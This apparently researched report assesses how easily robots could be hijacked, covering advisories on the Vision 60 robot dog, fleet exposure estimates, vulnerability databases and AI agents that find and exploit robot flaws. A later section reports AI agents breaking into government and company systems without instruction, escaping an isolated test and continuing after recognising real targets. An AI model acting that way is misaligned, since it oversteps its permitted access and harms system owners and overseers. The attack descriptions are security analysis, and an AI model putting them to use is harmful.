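Researchers have twice reported session flaws in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 robot dog. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) describes the unprotected control channel, which received a severity score of 9.2. The robot and its tablet exchanged commands without encryption or authentication, so an intruder could record the traffic, imitate the tablet and gain full control. The messages followed a widely documented format, which made imitation easier. The tablet can reach the robot over Wi-Fi or the 4G mobile network,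 so an attacker may not need to be nearby.

A second group of three flaws followed in July 2026. One is the open administration page already described. The other two concern a session that is already running, and INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) describes them separately.

In one of these attacks, an intruder with a modified version of the control app can join while the real operator is connected, because the robot doesn't check the app properly and allows more than one session at a time. The intruder can watch the live video and use some of the controls, while the operator stays connected and notices nothing. INCIBE gives this flaw a score of 7.7.

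The other attack locks out the real operator. An intruder on the local network places a computer between the tablet and the robot, which is possible because the messages carry no proof of who sent them. The intruder can then disconnect the operator, open their own session and prevent the operator from regaining control. This flaw has a higher score, 8.7, because the attack is easier to carry out, but an unnoticed observer could be worse for some owners. Losing control of the robot alerts a security team, which might otherwise keep showing a hidden second operator the site it is guarding.

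Both 2026 attacks require access to the same network as the robot. An intruder could have gained that access with the passwords left in the control app, which the 2025 advisory also lists. The two advisories cover different software versions, so it is unclear whether an intruder could still combine the flaws.

INCIBE wrote in July 2026 that "no solution has been reported at this time", the same sentence it had used nine months earlier. Modern Robotics found the July notice unchanged on 4 December 2026. Ghost Robotics may have given its military customers an update without announcing it, but an owner without written confirmation of a fix should assume that the flaws remain. Neither advisory lists any known attack that used the flaws.

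### The operator's workstation

A link with every protection in the table can still deliver an intruder's commands. Encryption and authentication protect messages only between the two computers that hold the keys. An intruder who takes over the operator's computer can send a false command without breaking either protection, because that computer will encrypt the command, attach a correct authentication code and give it the next sequence number. The robot then accepts the command as a valid message from its operator. The intruder can also change the picture on the operator's screen.

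Alemzadeh and colleagues demonstrated the equivalent attack at the robot's end of the link. They also listed ways real intruders had entered hospital networks, including a hijacked blood gas analyser and a phishing email that exposed the data of 3,300 patients. Neither incident involved a robot, but a workstation used to drive one may run the same email program and share a network with the same kinds of devices.

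Andersson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about cranes. Some controllers connect to a computer so the owner can reassign their buttons, and an intruder on that computer could install altered firmware on each controller. One manufacturer told the researchers that customers had asked to replace the person pressing the buttons with a computer. The team also searched a public index of internet-connected devices for the word "crane" and found 20 remote-desktop services open to the internet. They could not tell what machines, if any, those services controlled.

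A remote-operation centre, where staff at desks drive robots at many sites, would concentrate this risk. A hijacker at one desk could command every robot that desk is allowed to drive, without finding a flaw in any of them. None of the experiments described here tested a commercial centre, so the evidence comes from laboratory robots, crane controllers and ordinary office break-ins. The findings probably apply to a centre too, because the robot's checks depend on the computer that the intruder controls.

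Defences for operators are also less mature than defences for communication links. Sabouri rates defences on the nine-level technology readiness scale. Those for communication score 7 to 9, meaning people already use them in the field. Those for the operator's side and the robot's perception mostly score 3 to 5, the level of laboratory experiments.

An assessor should therefore find out which commands the robot rejects even from its authorized operator. If the robot itself enforces a boundary around its work area, someone who hijacks the operator's workstation cannot send the robot out of the building unless that workstation can also change the boundary.

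## Estimating how many robots are exposed

The checks described so far show whether a stranger could hijack one particular robot. To judge the wider danger, an assessor also needs to know how many such robots there are. Makers rarely publish that number, so the assessor has to build it up from its parts:

*exposed robots = robots in use × share a stranger can reach × share of those with a usable, unrepaired flaw*

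"Robots in use" leaves out machines that are in storage or scrapped. The second factor is the share of robots that are online if the intruder is distant, or within radio range if the intruder is nearby. The flaw must also be exploitable over that same connection. A humanoid that is online but has only a Bluetooth flaw isn't exposed to an intruder in another country, unless the intruder controls a device near it.

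The third factor must be calculated from the reachable robots alone. Suppose a company owns 100 robots and keeps half of them online. The online robots update themselves, so only 10 of them still have a certain flaw, compared with 40 of the offline ones. Multiplying the share of the whole fleet that has the flaw (half) by the share that is online (half) gives 25 exposed robots, but only the 10 online robots with the flaw are exposed.

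Any estimate also needs a date. When SharkNinja repaired its cloud on 20 July 2026, the number of Shark vacuums exposed through that flaw fell from perhaps hundreds of thousands to almost none.

### What the headline figures count

Reports on robot security may count flaws, models, robots seen on a network, or robots that someone actually commanded. UniPwn, the Bluetooth attack on Unitree's robots, has four CVE entries and published tests on two models. *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026), a report by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, lists five affected models, including the R1 humanoid. These are counts of flaws and models, so they don't show how many robots are exposed.

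The table compares fleets for which researchers disclosed a way in.

| Fleet | Robots reached or seen | What the researchers tested | Arms | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go1 | 1,919 listed over the years, 2 of them online | Took over each other's robots | No | Unitree withdrew the key in March 2025; the tunnel program remains |
| Yarbo yard robot | More than 11,000 tracked | Drove one robot with its owner's permission | No | Partly; unclear in July 2026 whether updates fixed everything |
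| DJI Romo | About 7,000 responded | Read data from a reviewer's robot; reported driving a friend's | No | DJI closed the gap between accounts in February 2026 |
| Shark vacuums | 1,517,605 seen, 673,816 gave a relevant reply | Ran commands on two purchased vacuums | No | Yes, July 2026 |
| Pudu service robots | No count; fleet of over 100,000 | Sent requests to the service; described no robot moving | Some models | Yes, August 2025 |
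| Aethon TUG | No count; several hospitals' servers open to the internet | Examined the servers and concluded that control was possible | No | Yes, hospital by hospital |
| Unitree G1, through the cloud | No count; "any" G1 online | Took over a G1 in a demonstration | Yes | Unclear |
| Unitree G1, through Bluetooth (UniBLEed) | No count | Took over two robots in one room | Yes | Cloud check since July 2026; firmware fix unconfirmed |

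Across all these cases, the researchers commanded roughly ten robots, nearly all of them their own or lent by their owners. They had good ethical reasons not to test more. The larger figures may still be right, since one successful test is good evidence that other robots with the same software are vulnerable, though it is weaker evidence about different models.

Few of the robots that researchers saw could do physical labour such as picking up a parcel. Almost 99 percent were Shark vacuums, which can carry a camera through a house but have no arms. Only the G1 and a few of Pudu's robots have arms, and the researchers published no count of them.

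### What a database of flaws can show

The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of known security flaws in robots, drones and the AI software that runs them on 2 December 2026. Modern Robotics reports the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November. An attacker could use 897 of the 1,134 assessed flaws (79 percent) over a network or from nearby. Using 8 of the others requires touching the hardware. To use the remaining 229, an attacker probably needs to be able to run programs on the machine already.

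Most of these records concern drones or AI software, and only 255 are specific to robots. An attacker could exploit 167 of the robot flaws, almost two-thirds, over a network without a login or any action by the user. That network could be a company's internal one, so fewer than two-thirds may be reachable from the internet. The group judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety, but this doesn't mean they have been used in attacks.

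The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255 robot flaws, about half, compared with 90 percent for AI software. This is a share of flaws, so it can't go straight into the formula, which requires a share of robots. The two shares may differ widely, because an unfixed flaw may affect only fifty laboratory machines when a fixed one affected a million vacuums. Makers may also have fixed some of the other 128 flaws without announcing it. And a published fix protects a robot only after somebody installs it, unless the repair is in the cloud.

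The count also depends on which robots researchers choose to study. They tend to examine affordable, well-known ones, such as the Go1 and the Shark vacuums. Expensive hospital or factory robots may have fewer recorded flaws simply because few independent researchers can get hold of them.

*Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* describes an older database, from Alias Robotics, that held just over 280 flaws at its launch. Of these, 236 were weaknesses in ROS 2, a widely used open-source toolkit for building robots. An EU-funded project had helped pay for the database, and Alias planned to use it to publish that project's findings on ROS 2. The share of ROS 2 flaws in the database, about five in six, is therefore not a reliable estimate of their share among all robot flaws.

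There is also little research on robot dogs. Sabouri collected 130 publications for his survey and classed only about 15 as peer-reviewed work validated on quadrupeds. Most of the rest came from related fields, such as drones and self-driving cars, or from makers' documents and security notices.

The new database may also have a commercial bias. Security firms benefit when people worry about robot flaws, and one such firm, VicOne, helped build the database. According to the community's page on CTFtime, a listings site for hacking competitions, its conference event is the work of researchers behind VicOne's laboratory. The records are public, though, so others can check the community's classifications.

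### How many robots are in use

Household robots far outnumber all others. Suppliers sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, 37 percent more than in 2024, according to an International Federation of Robotics (IFR) announcement published by LiveNews.co.nz as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). This implies that they sold about 25 million in 2024. If most of the robots from those two years still work, households may well have more than 50 million.

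In 2025, the 238 suppliers covered by the federation's figures sold almost 250,000 professional service robots, which carry goods, clean floors or guide visitors. About 117,500 of these were for transport and logistics. Actual sales were higher because the figures leave out other suppliers. In the United States, most customers for logistics robots now rent them. A rental company that maintains its robots remotely probably keeps them connected, so one company's login could be more useful to an intruder than many separate owners' logins.

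These are sales, which differ from the number in use. For industrial robots, IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) does estimate the number in use, at 5 million in 2025. Most are arms fixed to a factory floor, often behind a firewall. They could do useful work for a hijacker only where they stand, with whatever parts the factory supplies.

The best figures for quadrupeds come from Unitree's share prospectus. Unitree sold 33,294 quadrupeds from 2023 to 2025, almost six times as many as its 5,632 humanoids, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). *Unitree Going Public*, from the newsletter chinatechbite, puts Unitree's share of the quadruped market at roughly 70 percent but gives no basis for the figure. If that share is right and held for all three years, makers sold about 48,000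 quadrupeds worldwide.

Counts of humanoids vary more. For 2025, the research firm Omdia estimated roughly 13,000 (Ngo, 2026, *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*), while its competitor Counterpoint counted 16,000 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). The IFR's figure is lower, about 7,000, because it includes only humanoids taller than 140 centimetres. This excludes the G1, the humanoid with the best-documented flaws, which is about 130 centimetres tall.

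Estimates of humanoid robot shipments still differed in 2026. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) gives 19,100 for the first half of the year, an estimate by Smart Analytics Global. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000. A Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

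Definitions explain some of the difference. Unitree doesn't count its two-armed wheeled robots as humanoids, while Counterpoint's ranking includes Galbot, which sells a robot of that kind. A hijacker who wants a robot to do work would care more about its arms than its legs. Makers also publish production figures, which are higher than delivery figures. Unitree built more than 6,500 humanoids in 2025 and delivered more than 5,500. AgiBot, the largest maker, reported 20,000 humanoids by September 2026 in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), which is also a production total.

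Worldwide shipments of humanoid robots exceeded 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, with more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). The title of Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), which means "World shipments of humanoid robots exceeded 38,000 units", omits the period, so a reader could easily take the figure for every humanoid ever shipped. Adding Counterpoint's 2025 figure to the 38,000 brings the total to about 54,000.

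AgiBot shipped more than two-fifths of the humanoids in the first half of 2026, but the comparison table includes none of its fleets. Its robots may be more secure than Unitree's, or outsiders may have examined them less. Applying Unitree's record to all humanoids, or assuming that other makers' robots have no flaws, would be guessing about most of the market.

### How many can a stranger reach?

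The share of robots online is harder to find than the number sold. The IFR notes that most current humanoid applications are specialised and often need a human to teleoperate the robot, which requires a live link. But universities can keep a research robot off the internet, as ZHAW does.

The two research firms also differ on where humanoids work. Counterpoint assigns more than 60 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026 to entertainment, research and training-data production, 13 percent to manufacturing, and 5 percent to warehouses and logistics. Smart Analytics Global puts over 70 percent in industrial and commercial use. The categories may overlap, since a robot that dances at a shop opening is also in commercial use. But the difference matters to an assessor because a rented dancing robot and a factory robot are likely to be on very different networks.

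Radio range is becoming more important. According to Eastmoney, most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve customers in parks, shops and other public places. Hundreds of strangers a day may come within Bluetooth range of such a robot, far more than in a laboratory.

One way to count reachable robots is to scan the internet by trying to connect to public addresses and recording which services answer. Scans can find control servers that accept outside connections, such as some hospitals' servers for the TUG. But the results can be hard to interpret, as with the 20 remote desktops that Andersson and colleagues found by searching for "crane".

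A scan would also miss most of the fleets in the comparison table, because the Go1, the Yarbo, the Romo and the Shark vacuums all connected outward to a server. A scanner would have found only the server, not the number of robots connected to it. Researchers counted those robots from inside the service, using a key or login that it accepted. A low scan count is therefore weak evidence that few robots are exposed.

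### A low and a high estimate for humanoids

The following estimate covers humanoids that a distant stranger could hijack through the internet at one moment at the end of September 2026.

| Input | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids shipped since January 2025 | 48,000 | 62,000 | Published counts |
| Share still in use | 60% | 90% | Assumption |
| Share of those online at that moment | 10% | 50% | Assumption |
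| Share of those with a usable, unrepaired flaw | 1% | 30% | Assumption |
| **Exposed humanoids** | **about 30** | **about 8,400** | Product of the four inputs |

The low shipment figure is the sum of Omdia's 13,000 for 2025, Smart Analytics Global's 19,100 for the first half of 2026 and Counterpoint's 16,000 for the third quarter. The high figure is the sum of Counterpoint's 16,000 for 2025, the Chinese alliance's 30,000 for the first half of 2026 and the same Counterpoint figure for the third quarter. Leaving out earlier years makes little difference, since Unitree sold fewer than 140 humanoids in 2023 and 2024 combined.

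The two flaw shares reflect different assumptions about whether Unitree's repairs worked. The low case assumes that the ownership check added in July closed the main route, and that an intruder now has to rely on stolen logins or isolated mistakes. The high case assumes that every Unitree humanoid still has some flaw that a stranger can exploit over the internet, perhaps a password that is easy to work out from the serial number. Both research firms put Unitree's share of shipments in the first half of 2026 at 31 percent. Neither case includes an unknown flaw in AgiBot's robots, which could push the total above the high case.

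The high estimate is about 290 times the low one. The share of robots with a flaw accounts for a factor of 30 and the share online for a factor of 5, while shipments and the share still in use together account for less than a factor of 2. Better sales figures would therefore hardly narrow the range. Independent tests of the largest makers' cloud services and records of how many robots connect each day would narrow it much more.

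The number can also change suddenly. If someone found a new flaw in the cloud service of a maker with 30 percent of the market, the low case would rise from about 30 robots to about 860, then fall once the maker fixed the flaw. An intruder who kept such a flaw secret could wait to use it until the fleet had grown. By Counterpoint's figures, the total number of humanoids shipped since January 2025 more than tripled in the first nine months of 2026.

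The number of robots exposed to a nearby intruder has to be estimated separately. Unitree says it cannot repair the flaw in the G1's handheld radio on existing robots. According to chinatechbite, the company has built more than 10,000 G1s. This is plausible, because the prospectus and the two research firms together put Unitree's sales of all humanoids at between 11,500 and 12,600 by June 2026. Nearly all of those G1s may be vulnerable to someone close enough, but one person can be near only a few of them. Adding them to the internet estimate would greatly exaggerate how many robots a distant intruder could control.

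### Hijackings outside research

Exposure estimates show how many robots could be hijacked, but few public cases show anyone doing so maliciously. The clearest is from 2024, when somebody hijacked robot vacuums made by the Chinese company Ecovacs in American homes. Recorded Future says a remote hacker used the vacuums to broadcast obscenities and racial slurs, and links to an October 2024 Australian news report about a family that heard them. Unlike the researchers in the comparison table, the intruder did not have the owners' consent. The known result was harassment, and there is no sign that the intruder wanted the vacuums to do any work.

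The only public evidence about misuse of the Shark, Romo, Universal Robots and Vision 60 flaws consists of statements that none has been confirmed. DJI's statement about the Romo allowed for a few exceptions.

Evidence of hijacking by governments is weaker still. To illustrate the risk, Recorded Future invented a scenario in which 100 humanoids at a munitions factory send its layout to a state-sponsored spy, and a stranger steers one of them into a restricted area. The company's real military examples show why a government might want to control robots, but they involve armies using their own machines, such as the Ukrainian forces who captured a Russian position with only unmanned systems in April 2026.

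Recorded Future considers a major incident "almost certain" within the next decade but gives no calculation to support this forecast. The company sells threat intelligence, so it has a financial interest in such forecasts.

The number of other hijackings is unknown. Owners may blame a software fault if their robot wanders off, and may notice nothing if an intruder only watches through its cameras. A manufacturer could search its logs for accounts that sent commands to robots in many unrelated homes or companies and publish the number it found, but that count would miss intruders who used the owner's login.

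## Judging whether an AI can find and use the way in

People found most of the flaws described so far, and some of the work took months. To hijack robots on its own, an AI would have to learn how a product communicates, find a security check that the maker left out, use that gap to gain access, and get from one robot to the rest of the fleet. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out multi-step tasks, has already done this with a lawnmower, although people guided it.

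### An AI agent against three consumer robots

*Cybersecurity AI*, a security assessment published in March 2026 by Mayoral-Vilches, Laflamme, Apa and colleagues, describes how an agent called CAI examined the HOBOT window cleaner, the Hookii Neomow lawnmower and the Hypershell X, a motorised exoskeleton that helps people walk. CAI is an open-source tool from Alias Robotics, the Spanish company where Mayoral-Vilches works. The team gave it each product's name but no manuals or earlier research. CAI looked for network and radio connections, tested them for weaknesses and, where feasible, produced working attacks. A human operator guided the work and intervened for safety when tests reached the makers' cloud services.

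The agent helped find 38 flaws: 9 in the mower, 12 in the exoskeleton and 17 in the window cleaner. The team rated 30 of them high or critical.

The mower had a debugging service that gave root access to anyone on the same network, without a login. The agent used it to read the mower's login for Hookii's message broker, a fleet-wide credential. The broker's administration service still accepted its factory-default password, so the agent could list 267 connected mowers. The team reports confirming that it could publish commands to any of them, but doesn't describe a customer's mower moving. Putting the mower on an isolated Wi-Fi network would not have prevented this, because the mower also has a mobile-data connection with no documented off switch.

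The broker's records also listed an outside client that had stayed connected for 49 days and downloaded 725 megabytes. The team didn't identify the client, which could have belonged to a contractor working for Hookii or to an intruder who got in before the team did.

The exoskeleton accepted Bluetooth connections from anyone. Its app used a "pairing secret", but the maker's server gave it to any logged-in user who asked about any device, much as Unitree's cloud once did with the G1's keys. The team found 177 commands in the app, including some for the motors. They also suspected that a faulty calculation could reverse a motor, but hadn't confirmed this with a working attack.

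The team estimates that the agent worked for about 7 hours on all three robots, and would have taken 3 hours if three copies had worked at once. It estimates that experts would have needed 33 hours, and reports that the agent was three to five times faster on each robot. The team acknowledges that these times are approximate and not controlled measurements. The estimate for experts averages 11 hours per robot, but an independent human team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about 5 hours. If the agent spent a third of its 7 hours on the exoskeleton, it was only about twice as fast as that human team.

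*Cybersecurity AI* goes further and claims that anyone with access to such tools can now hack robots. The study didn't test this, because the team included some of the most experienced robot hackers in the field. A fairer test would give the agent to people with no security training. The DJI case offers some support for the claim, since Azdoufal reached thousands of vacuums with the help of an AI coding tool and wasn't looking for a flaw.

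Alias Robotics also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells robot security and the paper recommends developing the company's own defensive product into an AI-based one. This is a reason to discount the claim that AI has fundamentally changed robot security, but the Hookii result doesn't depend on that claim. A more important limit is that the flaws were elementary. An agent that finds an unprotected service on a lawnmower might still fail against a G1, whose makers encrypted its settings and obscured its programs.

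### Noticing a missing check

Many automated testing tools look for crashes, so they would probably miss a broker that lets one user command another user's robot without crashing. This flaw is a logic bug, which Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work. Here the rule is that only the owner may command the robot.

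Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tested how well its models find such bugs (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*). The researchers took 21 known bugs from four open-source projects and gave the model the code from before each repair. A bug counted as found if the model produced an input that made the old and repaired versions behave differently. The model got three tries at each bug.

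Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs by reviewing the code when it had to work out the rules for itself, and 20 when the researchers told it which rule to check. The success rate without this help has risen quickly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 bug, Opus 4.5 found 5, and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, found 15.

The higher figure may be the better guide for robots, because the ownership rule is easy to guess. But the four projects store data, decode images or compress files, and none is a cloud service. The model also had their source code. An intruder usually can't read the code on a robot maker's servers and has to send requests and study the replies.

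Anthropic (2026) keeps a public list of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. One of these flaws was in Temporal, a program that runs companies' automated jobs. It let users of one workspace change or delete jobs in another workspace on the same servers. The same kind of flaw made it possible to use one Shark vacuum's certificate to command another vacuum.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* describes the other test, which used a running service. The security company Aikido built an imitation gym-booking system with two flaws and connected an AI agent to it. The agent exploited a flaw in 9 of 10 runs. In two runs it also cancelled another user's reservation, which was possible because the system didn't check whose booking it was. Aikido planted the flaws, so the test can't show how often an agent would find one in a real robot's cloud service. It does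 suggest that an agent can exploit a missing ownership check without specialist knowledge of robots.

### Turning a flaw into a way in

If a broker accepts commands from strangers, an intruder needs only an ordinary message in the right format. An attack like UniBLEed, which combines several flaws, requires much more work. An exploit is a program or input that takes advantage of a flaw, and the evidence of AI progress is clearest in writing exploits.

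Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests that mostly measure whether an AI can find and use a way in. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026, was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. In one test that requires a model to complete a whole attack, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7 percent of runs and the less specialised Opus 4.8 in 16.6 percent.

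Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations rose in May to 262 percent above its 2025 level, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use, and more searching with older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw.

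Most robots have been checked for security flaws far less than curl has, so an older or cheaper model may be enough to find a way into many of them. Restricting access to the strongest models therefore probably protects robots less than it protects browsers and operating systems.

The strongest models matter more for well-protected targets. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (October 2026) described five attacks that an unreleased model built against Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. The Linux attack gave remote control of a computer without the user doing anything. The Hookii mower runs Linux, although the flaw may not affect its version. The Chrome attack needed one click and could be useful against a workstation used to drive a fleet.

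AI attacks on well-defended networks are still poorly tested. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. According to Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, the institute could not determine whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The institute's tests predate Mythos 5 and the attacks that Anthropic described in October. A company that runs robots from a remote-operation centre may have such defences, but a family with a robot lawnmower almost certainly doesn't.

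Getting from one robot to the rest of the fleet is often the easiest part for an AI agent. In the Hookii case, the broker supplied the list of mowers and accepted the same login for all of them. If each robot has its own key and the server checks ownership, an agent would have to break into every robot separately, and its speed would help much less.

### Break-ins that nobody requested

In the robot study and in Anthropic's bug hunts, people told the AI to look for flaws, but an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website without such an instruction. On 18 June 2026, the agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that it reached non-public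 files as well as public ones.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) draws on the email OpenAI later sent to the Australian government. The agent found a way to make the server run instructions sent through its public reporting interface, without an account or password. The flaw resembles the command injection in Unitree's Wi-Fi setup.

Claude has also found and used ways into systems unprompted. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which the model used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic found minimal real-world harm.

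Other agents were told to attack certain systems but broke into different ones. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test and had then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations during hacking tests. It later found a fourth. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

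According to CyberScoop, the models in the first three cases reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and continued. Mythos 5 noticed the signs but concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the system date was in 2026. An unreleased model, the newest of the three, stopped.

Such break-ins seem rare in the records Anthropic has searched. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work found no further case as serious as these four. That count excludes the less serious unintended actions Anthropic published a month later.

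None of these agents looked for a robot or tried to obtain physical labour, but the Medicare and gym cases suggest how an agent could end up using someone else's robot during an ordinary task. An agent asked to move a parcel, for example, might have access to a robot service that doesn't check ownership, and use a stranger's robot because it is the nearest one available. This is speculative, but the agent wouldn't need a long-term plan to acquire robots.

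### What remains hard for a program without a body

In the March study, people had already obtained the robots. The mower was on the testers' network, and the other two were within Bluetooth range. An AI working from a data centre would have had no such access. The Shark attack also began with somebody taking a vacuum apart.

An AI could pay a person to buy and open a robot. If the robot contains a fleet-wide credential, opening one is enough, so the cost per hijacked robot could be very small. Sometimes the AI needs only the robot's phone app, which anyone can download. CAI worked out the window cleaner's complete Bluetooth command format from its app and also found credentials for the cloud service there.

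Testing would be harder for an AI without its own robot, however, because it would have to experiment on strangers' robots. A failed attempt might make a machine restart or move unexpectedly, and the maker could notice the same fault in many homes.

Bluetooth range is a more persistent obstacle, because the AI first has to control a device near the robot. One infected computer might be enough in a warehouse. To reach robots in separate private homes, the AI would have to control a different device near almost every one, so a flaw in the maker's cloud would be far more useful.

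Working unnoticed seems easier than one might expect, at least on ordinary computers. CyberScoop reports that two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first cases hadn't detected the intrusion before Anthropic contacted them. OpenAI noticed the Medicare break-in only in mid-August, about two months after it happened, and told the Australian government on 10 September. These agents may not have been trying to hide, so a careful intruder might stay undetected for longer.

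Physical work is harder to hide, because people nearby may notice a robot walking to the door with a box. An AI company can also search the transcripts of an agent running on its servers, although the searches by OpenAI and Anthropic found the break-ins weeks or months later. An agent using a downloadable model on a rented computer would leave the model's developer no transcripts to search.

### Whether intruders or makers gain more

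A robot maker could use the same agents before an intruder does. It has spare robots, the source code and authority over its own servers, all of which an outsider may lack. If the March study's times are even roughly right, a maker could have had each of those three robots tested in a few hours, though the robots would stay vulnerable until someone repaired the flaws.

Anthropic's public list gives the best available figures on this gap. They cover open-source software and the year to 2 November 2026:

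| Progress of the flaws | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Flaws that outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
| Flaws that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws that went to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws that Anthropic knows the maintainers have repaired | 629 |

Maintainers had repaired about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Some reports were too recent for a repair, and 3,225 had gone to maintainers without an outside check, so a few may have been mistaken. Still, Anthropic identifies human checking as the step that delays disclosure. The flaws include a critical one in wolfSSL, an encryption library common in small connected devices, that let an attacker forge certificates. A robot containing the library would remain vulnerable until its maker sent out an update.

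Large companies have had trouble keeping up too. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs* reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 critical flaws in a month, faster than people could check and repair them. In April, Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) quotes a manager who described the repair work as "a mad dash".

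A company can do better with systems it controls completely. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) describes such an effort, although an "issue" may be much less serious than a flaw that lets a stranger in. A robot maker also controls its own cloud, so AI testing could help owners most quickly there.

AI may eventually give defenders a more lasting advantage by proving that certain flaws are absent. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A proof covers only the property that engineers specify. They could prove that a broker never overflows its memory, but Ben might still be able to command Anna's robot unless they also specified and proved the ownership rule.

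The robot makers in the March study did not come close to doing this. The team tried to contact all three, and Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports". The team also chose not to request CVE numbers for any of the 38 flaws, because it thinks the catalogue does little to get flaws repaired. Even if that is true, the decision makes it harder for owners to learn about the flaws.

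Publishing a flaw also helps intruders more than it used to. *Cybersecurity AI* cites research in which AI reproduced working exploits for published flaws at an average cost of $2.77 each. At that price, an intruder could afford to try every new entry in the catalogue. The time allowed for repairs is getting shorter. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws from January 2027, whereas SharkNinja needed 141 days to repair its cloud.

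Nobody has measured whether AI has made robots easier or harder to hijack overall. Evidence from other software suggests the answer varies by maker. Makers that can repair their servers quickly, as DJI and Pudu did, could use AI to find the next flaw before intruders do. If a maker ignores reports, or has to update every robot separately, faster discovery mainly helps intruders. An assessor can ask a maker whether it has had an AI agent test its cloud with two customer accounts, and how long its last serious repair took to reach every robot.

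## Judging whether an AI could drive the robots it reached

An AI that has broken into a robot still has to know which commands will get a job done. Some robots handle part of this themselves. A G1 humanoid keeps its own balance, and a BellaBot delivery robot finds its own way. But a robot with arms also needs moment-by-moment decisions about where its hands should go. The owner usually leaves these to a human operator or a control model trained for the task, while an AI hijacker has to supply its own means of control.

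### Which of the robots have hands

Most of the robots in the disclosed cases, including all the vacuums and yard machines, have no arms and can't pick anything up. Aethon's TUG can carry things only after a person has loaded it. The Go2, B2 and Vision 60 robot dogs have no arm unless the owner adds one.

The robots with arms are Unitree's humanoids, Pudu's FlashBot and Universal Robots' factory arms, but these arms don't always have hands or grippers. In *Claude plays robotics*, a set of experiments at Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) simulated a G1 with 29 joints in its legs, waist and arms, and no fingers. Unitree sells fingers as an option, and Universal Robots leaves the choice of gripper to the owner. A G1 without fingers could push a door open but couldn't hold a plug, so an assessor should record what is attached to each arm as well as the robot's model name. No robot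 picked anything up in the hijackings described so far.

### How an AI could supply the skill

One option is a general model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which can interpret images and use software tools but was not built for any particular robot. The model receives a camera picture, the arm's current position and an instruction. It returns a target for the hand, such as a point just above a cup, with the gripper open. Ordinary software then calculates the joint angles that will put the hand there (inverse kinematics) and moves the arm. The model gets a new picture and chooses the next target. To make a robot walk, the model sends speeds instead of hand targets.

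The other option is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. It learns largely from recordings of people teleoperating robots. It can run on the robot or on a server and usually produces a short series of movements at a time.

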